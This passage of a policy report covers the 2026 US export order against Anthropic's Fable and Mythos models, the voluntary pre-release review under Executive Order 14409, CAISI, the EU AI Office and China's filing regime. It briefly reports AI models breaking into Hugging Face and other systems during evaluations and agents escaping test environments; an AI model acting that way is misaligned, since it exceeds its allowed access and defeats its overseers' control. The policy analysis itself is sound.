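| Person | Legal position from 12 June | Actual access from 12 June | Mythos 5 from 26 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| American at an approved organisation | No licence needed | None | Yes |
| Canadian colleague at the same organisation | Licence needed | None | Yes |
| Foreign engineer at Anthropic | Licence needed | None | Yes |
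| British government tester in London | Licence needed | None | Licence still needed |

The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June, eighteen days after imposing them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic began to restore Fable 5 worldwide. In its statement, the company described Mythos 5 as cleared for American organisations, so foreign partners may have waited longer for it.

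At the same time, Anthropic promised to give federal authorities new frontier models to test before release and to assign research teams to the government's security concerns. It also promised to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of safeguard bypasses. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick had already recorded a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases".

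The government has not published a list of conditions, so outsiders cannot tell which promises it demanded and which Anthropic offered. These promises have little to do with exports and mostly concern pre-release review, which Executive Order 14409 had made voluntary ten days before the first letter. Anthropic has just lost its best products for eighteen days and is preparing to sell shares to the public, so it may not feel free to decline a voluntary test.

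### Is access to a model an export?

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines the two provisions Lutnick relied on. Section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 Act lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It expressly allows the department to do this by informing one company, which helps the government's case. But it applies to technologies that officials have identified through a process that involves several departments and public comment. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed the required process and, if not, what allowed him to skip it. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they requested an answer by 26 June.

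The other provision, section 744.22(b) of the regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in certain countries, such as China and Russia. A model that is very good at hacking could plausibly create that risk. But Lutnick applied the provision to every foreigner, including people such as Canadian programmers who have no obvious link to military intelligence in those countries.

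Both provisions apply only if Anthropic was exporting something. But customers use Fable 5 remotely, and its weights stay on the provider's servers. BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the provider does not hand over the underlying technology or source code. Companies relied on those opinions for years, and BIS still had them on its website in June 2026.

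The deemed-export rule raises the same difficulty for foreigners inside the United States, since it applies only when a company "releases" technology or source code to them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that BIS said in 2016 that the mere possibility of access was not a release. The rule also excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Fable's customers receive even less than object code, because they never see the model.

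The pending Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would let BIS control remote access to items under its jurisdiction. Mayer Brown argues that Congress would not need this bill if BIS already had the power that Lutnick's letter assumed. That argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt, and judges are wary of reading much into an unfinished bill. The November chip rule may be better evidence. To stop Chinese firms from renting chips abroad, officials put a condition on shipping the chips instead of treating the rental itself as an export.

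The order had a much stronger legal basis where it applied to some of Anthropic's own staff. An engineer who can open or copy the weights has the technology itself, so giving a foreign engineer that access is probably a deemed export. The entry for model weights, 4E091, was also still in the regulations in June, although BIS had said it would not enforce the rule that created it. Neither point would justify cutting off a customer who only asks the model questions.

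### The government's best case

The government's most interesting argument concerns distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused DeepSeek and other Chinese labs of copying its models' abilities this way. If a rival can copy much of a model's ability through its public interface, a ban on exporting the weights achieves little unless it also covers access. But because distillation takes so many questions, an order aimed at it would limit suspicious bulk use and would not need to stop a dentist in Lyon who asks ten questions a day.

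The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another approach, which is to treat individual answers as exports. The control list already covers some hacking tools and the technology for developing them. If Fable wrote a working attack program for a user in Moscow, Anthropic might well have exported controlled technology, regardless of where the model's weights were stored. This theory could support an order covering particular kinds of output, but Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole, including harmless uses such as translation, and did not identify any controlled item that they would help to produce.

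The government also has a procedural advantage, because the 2018 Act exempts export-control decisions from the statute people ordinarily use to challenge federal agencies. A challenger generally has to show that the department plainly exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, and judges tend to trust the executive on national security. An order with weak legal reasoning could therefore survive a challenge.

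The challengers still seem to have the better argument on the text of the law, at least for ordinary customers. The regulations already restrict American support, including services, for Chinese and Russian military intelligence, so BIS could have issued a narrower order telling Anthropic to look for such users and block them. That order would have been less certain to work, because spies lie about who they are, but much easier to defend in court.

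### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

Anthropic did not sue over the June order, but its customer Legion LegalTech did. The San Jose company makes software that helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases, and its programmers are in Canada. On 23 June it asked the federal court in Washington to set the order aside. It also planned to seek a preliminary injunction, according to 商傳媒's *美政府限Anthropic AI模型外國存取 法務科技商提告爭權益* (2026). Legion described the harm as existential, because a software company that loses the best tools for a few weeks cannot later catch up with its competitors.

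Legion argued that the order exceeded the department's powers and that Fable's answers are "informational materials" like those the emergency powers law exempts. The government withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, which left little for a judge to block. No ruling has emerged on whether the order was lawful. Courts can sometimes hear a case after the government backs down if it is likely to repeat the action, but Legion would have had to show that this was a real prospect.

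BIS therefore never had to defend its claim that access to a model is an export. The claim was never rejected either, so BIS could still send the same letter to OpenAI or Google.

### Using trade law to make models safer

An is-informed letter works very quickly. The Commerce Department used one to take a leading model away from its customers in one evening, without a hearing or a public account of the flaw. A power this fast would be valuable if a new model were helping attackers shut down hospitals, especially since no other statute clearly lets an official switch off an American model.

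However, the order did not forbid Americans to use Fable 5. Americans, including criminals, lost access only because Anthropic could not sort its users by citizenship. If AI companies respond by collecting passports, the next such order could leave the model available to every American, including those who want to break into a hospital's computers. Export rules restrict access by nationality, which is a poor guide to whether a user is dangerous.

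Export law also does not require the government to treat similar models alike. If GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, as Anthropic claimed, restricting Fable alone did little for security. The four members of Congress asked whether the department had tested other models against the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to have the order lifted. A safety regulator would normally publish the answers before it acted. Without those answers, some observers suspected the administration was punishing Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon. Just Security noted the department could end the speculation by explaining the threat. Mayer Brown suggests BIS could use a temporary category on the control list to set technical thresholds that apply to every developer.

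Export controls also cannot do much about a model whose weights are already public, since the regulations generally do not cover published software. A foreign group could download an equally capable open-weight model and remove its safeguards. American officials ran into a similar problem when they tried to restrict encryption software in the 1990s.

The June order also barred foreign staff without permanent residence from using the model their own company had built. American labs depend heavily on foreign-born researchers. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that the order would persuade many Chinese-born researchers to go home, which would help the country the controls are supposed to hold back. The order lasted eighteen days, probably too short a time to cause an exodus, but a researcher choosing between San Francisco and Beijing now has to consider that it might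 happen again. Employers cannot easily avoid the problem by hiring only citizens, because American law restricts citizenship discrimination.

The order restricted allies as much as rivals. It made no exception even for staff at Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that losing the models had weakened allied countries' cyber capabilities. Dean Ball, who briefly worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, found it absurd that the government wanted to sell advanced chips to China while keeping the best models from Britain.

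The law did not require the government to exclude its allies. Chip rules have long distinguished between friendly and hostile countries, and Lutnick could have done the same with the models. But an allied government has no right to be consulted about such a letter and no clear way to appeal it. A British bank that relies on an American model for its security therefore has to plan for losing access overnight, and the surest backup is a model whose weights it already holds, even if that model is worse.

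## Who can review, delay or stop a release?

No American official has general legal power to stop a company from releasing an AI model. The export order of June 2026 came close, but it reached Anthropic's Fable 5 three days after the public launch, based on the dates in the AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*. That summer the Trump administration also arranged for officials to test frontier models before release. This review is formally voluntary, and most of its rules are secret. The European Union has stronger formal powers and can order a company to withdraw a model. Britain tests models by agreement, while California and New York rely mostly on disclosure.

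### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June after weeks of infighting over how strict it should be, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model, while some in the industry wanted 14 days, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order allows up to 30 days.

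Much of the order concerns ordinary computer security. Under section 2, the Treasury sets up a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators coordinate the search for software flaws and the release of patches. CISA must help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. Under section 4, the attorney general must prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Section 3, which has three clauses, covers the review of new models.

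Under clause (a), the Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified benchmark that tests how good a model is at hacking. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model scores high enough to be a "covered frontier model". The text in the Federal Register refers only to "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company isn't guaranteed to learn why its model qualified.

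Clause (b) describes the voluntary framework. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the first outside users. The 30 days end when those "trusted partners" get the model, and the order doesn't limit how long the partner stage can last before public release. A company that used the full 30 days and then spent six weeks with partners would release the model to the public about ten weeks after giving the government access.

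Under clause (c), nothing in section 3 authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. A White House official later cited this as a bar on federal licensing, but the clause applies only to section 3 and does not affect other laws, so it did not stop the Commerce Department from using export controls ten days later.

Like most executive orders, this one creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer that thought the NSA had misjudged its model could not sue under the order.

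*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the arrangement as voluntary in form but backed by "significant institutional architecture". That seems right. Once agencies have secure facilities, trained testers and a working benchmark, Congress could make the review compulsory with a fairly short law.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies had 60 days to write the framework, and a White House official said they finished by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials went through it with selected companies. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among them, and SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) adds Google. Officials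 told the companies that the White House would not publish the document. They still planned to promote it at a public event later that month, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026).

Outsiders know about the framework's contents only through leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, which relies on people briefed about the meetings, reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. That sounds broader than the order's test of hacking skill, but the framework does not clearly define either phrase. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, few employees may use it, and detailed logs record who does. Officials from several parts of the administration take part, so no single office is responsible for the result.

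Officials encouraged companies to hand over models that are nearly ready for release instead of early versions, so that the government tests something close to what customers will get. But by then the company has spent most of the money and probably planned a launch date, so a serious problem is expensive to fix. A late review also doesn't prevent earlier accidents inside a lab. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, and Anthropic later confirmed three break-ins by its own models.

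The framework leaves out open-weight models. This is strange from a safety point of view, because a mistaken release of weights cannot be undone. The government may have felt it had little choice, since it cannot make Chinese developers submit their models and does not want to handicap American developers. A company that disliked the review could in principle avoid it by publishing its weights, though it would give up much of the revenue from its model.

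Chris McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the secrecy "baffling". In September more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). Their letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) helped to lead, warned of a loss of public trust. *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials had also left most smaller and open-source developers out of the August preview. Those developers may not volunteer for a review they know nothing about. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) discussed what it leaves unclear.

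There is a decent argument for keeping the benchmark itself secret. If the questions were public, a company could train its model to fail them, and hackers would learn which weaknesses worry the NSA. But that argument doesn't justify hiding who reviews a model, how long they may take or what happens if they find a problem.

### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a review in June, before the framework existed. According to Axios, Sam Altman discussed the model on 24 June with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. The White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology asked OpenAI to limit the first release to government-approved partners. Axios said this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its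 launch. Its source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

About 20 companies got access to GPT‑5.6 on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI wrote that it had told the government about the partners' participation, and that such a process should not become "the long-term default". It is unclear whether officials could remove a company from the list, because Axios' source spoke of approved partners, whereas OpenAI wrote only of keeping the government informed. If officials had a veto, they controlled who used the model during those two weeks.

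CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 8 July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*), but he did not describe any of them, so outsiders cannot tell whether the review made GPT-5.6 safer. He seemed content with government testing as long as it was "understandable, fair and quick".

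### Is this licensing in all but name?

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the fullest case that the government now in effect licenses AI releases. It concedes that no single step creates a licensing regime, but argues that the steps together do, because officials now determine the standards, the early users and the release date. Some critics on the right agree. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, told Semafor that the White House was concocting a "de facto licensing regime".

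The administration denies this. After the GPT-5.6 report, a White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

Strictly speaking, the official is right. A licensing law forbids an activity without official permission, and no law forbade OpenAI to launch GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. OpenAI also had some of its own reasons for caution. In its announcement, it said it was phasing the release partly because it was uncertain how people might combine the model with other tools. It had also been working with officials on the launch since before Anthropic lost its models.

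But Anthropic had reportedly resisted a voluntary request before it got the export letter, so OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that refused. When OpenAI received its own request two weeks later, it complied but said publicly that it disliked the arrangement. TechTarget questions whether vendors that want federal contracts would feel free to decline a voluntary review.

So GPT-5.6 was released much as if it needed a licence. It is less certain that every frontier model now needs one. Google gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model in July, with no public sign of a dispute. The clearest test would be for a leading developer to decline the review and launch anyway, but none appears to have tried.

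In some ways the current arrangement is worse for a company than a licensing law, which would normally come with published criteria, a deadline, written reasons for a refusal and an appeal. A license would also give the company some protection after release. Nobody officially approved GPT-5.6, so the Commerce Department could have sent OpenAI an export letter the morning after the launch without contradicting any earlier decision.

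The public also has reason to worry. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical in which the administration secretly makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refuses the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but no published rule would prevent it.

### CAISI

CAISI is the government's main civilian tester of frontier models. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that mostly writes technical standards. CAISI can't require developers to submit their models, so it relies on agreements with them. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it test their models before release, and Anthropic renegotiated an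 earlier deal, according to Tom's Hardware (*Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*). Cybersecurity Dive called the agreements a significant reversal for an administration that had scrapped AI security reviews as too burdensome.

The think tank IFP puts CAISI's operating budget at only $15 million. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year with overheads, that budget would pay for 60 people and leave nothing for computing. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to establish CAISI in law, thinks it probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. With so few people, CAISI depends on developers' experts to explain their models, as it did with GPT-5.6. Their help probably improves the tests, but it also gives the company some influence over what the testers examine.

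CAISI also lost its director in July. Chris Fall resigned after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily, according to Morris in *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*.

CAISI may not be free to publish its test results. On 26 June the Office of Senator Budd (2026) sent the White House a letter about reports that someone had directed CAISI to stop publishing them. If those reports are right, customers cannot tell whether a model was released despite failing some of the tests.

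The June order gives CAISI no role by name. It only tells the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to consult the Commerce Department through NIST's director, a requirement missing from the May draft. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* cites press reports that CAISI should nevertheless play a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards. The essay argues that writing CAISI into law would at least make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish.

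The NSA has one great advantage over CAISI, which is that it knows more about hacking than almost anyone. It can test a model against flaws that no civilian has heard of. But it also breaks into foreign computers, so when a new model finds a flaw in widely used software, the NSA may prefer to keep the flaw secret and exploit it. Representative Lori Trahan argues that oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). It might be sensible to let the NSA run the hacking tests and have a civilian agency decide what to do about the results.

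### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a task force to coordinate the whole federal effort on AI, which he has tried to rebrand as "super intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) names three other officials:

- Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition agency
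- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief
- Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office

According to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026), Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members of the Super Intelligence Force. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

*Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force has no statutory authority and no budget. It held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter. *Trump's AI task force starts work* (Stan, 2026) reports that this started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. The members also agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity,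 and "model control and accountability". According to the White House, they discussed no new laws or rules.

Part of the Force's work concerns the accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk signed at the White House in September. Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign. The one-page accord has no penalties or timetable. Trump has called it "morally binding".

The Force's most practical project is a system, which Michael is building, for labs to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The Force's leaders have told companies that they will not tolerate late reports. Its members have the power to punish companies, although the group itself does not. Ferguson's FTC is already investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and the independent evaluator METR over AI agents that escaped their test environments,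 and Michael wrote the memo that justified Anthropic's supply-chain designation.

A lab's lawyers might therefore wonder whether an honest early warning would be used as evidence in an FTC case or a contract dispute. The United States has dealt with a similar problem in aviation by having pilots report many of their mistakes to NASA instead of to the regulator that could suspend them. Pilots who report promptly also get some protection from penalties. The Force has not announced anything comparable for AI.

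### The EU's AI Office

The European Union's AI Act applies to general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever their developers are based. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, including with adversarial attacks, reduce the risks it finds, protect the weights and report serious incidents.

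Those duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents from a developer. If doubts remain, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and ask for access to the source code. It can then ask the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the EU market.

The Act calls such a measure a "request", but a company that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €50 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €1.5 billion. The company can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

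Developers do not need permission from the EU's AI Office to launch a model. Many follow a code of practice that has them send the office a safety report around the time they release each new model, so an order to withdraw a model would usually come after customers had started using it. The order would also apply only in the EU, so criminals in other countries could still rent a dangerous American model. The EU AI Act gives the office little power over a model that a lab uses internally or supplies only to American partners, and it exempts systems used solely for defence or national security.

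The AI Office's powers, including the power to order a model's withdrawal, are still new. European businesses depend on American models, so a withdrawal could easily hurt a user such as a German hospital more than the American company that developed the model. This will make the AI Office reluctant to order one.

### Britain's institute

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department, tests frontier models but has no legal power to require developers to provide them. Developers cooperate largely because the tests are useful to them. The institute has hired researchers from leading labs, has several times as much money as CAISI and publishes some of its results.

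Its access depends on the US government as well as the developers. The June export letter cut the institute off from Fable 5, and the new framework might also restrict its access, but less visibly. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could count as a trusted partner. The British government did not respond to Axios' questions, and the EU declined to comment. If foreign testers have to wait until the American review ends, they may get a model only days before its launch.

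### California and New York

California's law on frontier models took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it and follow their own published safety frameworks. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

This makes some of the companies' voluntary promises enforceable. If OpenAI's framework promised a certain test before launch and OpenAI skipped it, California could sue. But OpenAI writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons. A million-dollar penalty is less than a large lab earns in an hour, so bad publicity is probably the greater deterrent.

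New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. The legislature first passed a version that would have banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban, the only provision in either state's legislation that could have stopped a launch.

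The federal government may yet override both states. A bipartisan draft bill in June would temporarily pre-empt certain state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Justice Department has also joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination.

### The reviewers compared

| Reviewer | Legal force | Independence from security agencies | Published criteria | Power to block a release | Right of appeal |
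|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework under Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary | Low: the NSA's director decides which models count | No | None under the order | None |
| CAISI | Agreements with developers | Civilian, but works with security agencies | No fixed pass mark | None | None, but a developer can decline |
| Super Intelligence Force | None of its own | Low: the intelligence director leads it | No | None of its own | None |
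| EU AI Office | Binding law, with fines | Civilian | Yes | Can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU, usually after launch | EU courts |
| UK AI Security Institute | Agreements with developers | Civilian, with close security ties | Some methods and results | None | None, but a developer can decline |
| California | Binding law, with fines | Civilian | Yes, though developers write their own frameworks | None | State courts |
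| New York (from January 2027) | Binding law, with fines | Civilian | Yes, though developers write their own frameworks | None | State courts |

The American bodies that see a model before its launch have no formal power to stop it, and the European body that can have it withdrawn usually acts after the launch. Suppose an American company has a model that can shut down electricity grids, and its chief executive plans to launch it on Monday against the advice of its own testers. CAISI might know about the danger if the company had agreed to a test, but could not delay the launch. The NSA's director could declare the model covered, but that would place no duty on the company. California could sue afterwards if the launch broke the company's own framework. The AI Office could demand that the company withdraw the model from the European market, but even an urgent demand would take time.

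An export letter would be the fastest legal tool, but it would apply only to foreign users, and a court might strike it down. Lutnick or Wiles would probably call the chief executive over the weekend, and the company would probably agree to wait, as OpenAI did with a much less dangerous model. If it refused, no law would clearly stop it from selling the model to Americans on Monday.

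## How does China's government steer its AI companies?

A Chinese company cannot lawfully offer a new chatbot to the Chinese public until the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), has accepted its filing. No American agency has a comparable power. Chinese officials also influence which chips AI companies buy, who invests in them, where their staff may travel and what technology leaves the country.

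| Tool | Who acts | Case from 2025 or 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Filing and security assessment | CAC and its provincial offices | 133 more services filed in September and October 2026 |
| Data and cybersecurity review | CAC | Summons to Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected back doors in its H20 chip |
| Party organisations | Communist Party committees inside firms | A 2025 law endorsing their political role, but no known decision about a model |
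| Procurement | Ministries and local governments | DeepSeek-based assistants in a Shenzhen district government, February 2025 |
| Compute | CAC and economic planners | Instructions in September 2025 to stop buying an Nvidia chip |
| State-owned partners | SASAC, the regulator of state-owned companies | Adoption of DeepSeek by the three state telecoms operators, February 2025 |
| Travel limits | Government agencies, through employers | Approval for trips abroad by top AI staff, May 2026 |
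| Investment limits | National Development and Reform Commission, the state planner | Order to Meta to unwind its purchase of Manus, April 2026 |
| Technology transfer | Commerce and science ministries | Draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, October 2026 |

### From filing to release

The filing duty comes from 2023 rules on generative AI. They cover services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes almost any public chatbot. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* found the filing procedures poorly formalised and constantly changing, but the usual steps are fairly clear.

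A company first tests its model against a national standard. According to the compliance firm Tech Jacks Solutions, the standard requires at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. It also requires 500 prompts that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, so a model cannot pass simply by refusing to discuss politics.

Next, the company talks informally to the provincial CAC office. No regulation requires this step, but Tech Jacks Solutions says all companies take it. An official who thinks the model isn't ready can presumably say so here, which delays the launch without a formal refusal that the company could challenge. The provincial office then reviews the formal application and sends it to the CAC in Beijing for a final decision. If the CAC accepts it, the company gets a filing number, which it must display to users.

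The state can still stop the service after that. App stores must check the paperwork before listing it, and the CAC can take down services that have not filed, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). Companion chatbots need a separate security assessment once they reach certain thresholds, such as one million registered users. The founder of the AI service Alien Chat faces criminal prosecution over pornographic content its AI generated.

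A business that builds on another company's filed model, such as a travel agency in Chengdu that connects its booking page to one, only has to register with the local office. By the end of October 2026, companies had filed 1,245 services and registered 955 such applications, according to *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Filed services numbered 796 at the end of February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* (2026). The CAC therefore accepted about 56 a month between then and the end of October, but it does not say how many it rejected. Foreign companies go through the same process. Apple completed a filing in November to bring its AI features to tablets and laptops in China, according to a headline on Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案*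 (2026).

This system can block a release, but officials designed it mainly to control what chatbots say. The 31 risks are mostly about content, from subversion to discrimination and breaches of privacy. Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) treats the system as ready for more dangerous models, but a model could pass while being extremely good at hacking power stations. The 2023 rules also do not cover a model that a lab uses only internally or offers only to foreigners.

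Outsiders can't check how well companies test for other dangers. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released since 2021. It found published safety results for 31, only nine of which had results published by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run more tests in private, and the filing process requires some. But CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, a Georgetown University research centre's translation of the national standard, notes that fierce competition makes it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are.

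The Chinese government is turning its attention to a wider range of AI risks. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 provides for stronger monitoring of AI risks, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*. In July, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported that the authorities had started building a safety benchmark for concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations. Chinese policymakers have also been preparing for some of the loss-of-control risks that worry researchers at Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

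### Chips, customers and party committees

AI companies need compute, and the government has a say over much of China's supply. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia had made for China. *Two Can Play at That Game* (Jordamøn, 2026) describes Beijing blocking chips that Washington had spent years deciding whether to sell, while Huawei's replacements went into mass production. Blocking these chips helps Huawei, but it can leave a lab with worse hardware than it would have chosen.

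The state also offers compute. China's current five-year plan calls for government purchases of computing services, compute leasing and a national system to monitor and allocate capacity, according to The Cairo Review. SASAC is also pushing large state-owned companies to invest in computing. A start-up that cannot buy enough chips may have to rent computing power from one of them, which would give it a strong reason to follow official priorities.

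State customers matter for similar reasons. The telecoms operators China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom all adopted DeepSeek's models in February 2025, and Shenzhen's Futian district began using 70 DeepSeek-based "digital employees" for office tasks the same month. That autumn the national cybersecurity standards committee issued specifications for models used in government, according to Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025). A developer that wants public contracts will probably build to those specifications even if no law requires it.

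Party committees are the hardest of these tools to assess. The Communist Party's constitution calls for a party organisation wherever at least three party members work, and company law obliges firms to support its activities. Under the Private Economy Promotion Law of 2025, these organisations should give private businesses political guidance. The state also holds board seats in some firms. A state-backed entity has held 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and one of its three board seats since 2021. But there is no well-documented case from 2025 or 2026 of a party committee delaying or changing a model. Committees may settle such matters quietly, or they may spend their time on study sessions and recruitment.

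### People, deals and technology

Some of the newer limits are meant to keep AI expertise in China. Government agencies now require some leading AI staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before they travel abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that employers ask engineers to hand in their passports, saying their work may involve state or commercial secrets. The request is sometimes presented as company policy and sometimes as government guidance, so an engineer may not know where to object.

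Moving abroad doesn't necessarily put an AI company beyond the Chinese government's reach. Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders, had left China before Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion, but China's state planner still ordered Meta to unwind the deal. The authorities also investigated whether Manus and other departing start-ups had broken export control laws, according to a Reuters report based on anonymous sources and carried by The Straits Times as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

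The same report describes meetings in June and early July at which the commerce ministry discussed limiting foreign access to China's best models. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai attended. Officials raised the idea of treating leaks of AI technology as national security offences and restricting who could fund AI start-ups.

The draft rules that followed on 16 October were milder. They cover 23 AI technologies and would require a licence to deploy some models abroad, but they exempt access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A German manufacturer could therefore keep sending questions to a restricted model in China, but the developer might need a licence to install a copy in Stuttgart. This would preserve foreign users' access while leaving the weights under Chinese control. The American order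 against Anthropic in June was harder on foreign users because it treated remote use as an export.

Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) describes a stricter category that would ban some exports altogether. The banned exports would include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, critical infrastructure or core government work.

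### Why Beijing allows open weights

*Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, recounts how Chinese labs lost access to the best American chips in late 2022 and then saw OpenAI launch ChatGPT. Open-weight models soon became central to the labs' effort to catch up. These models let Chinese developers build on each other's work and attracted foreign users who might never have paid an unfamiliar Chinese company for a closed service.

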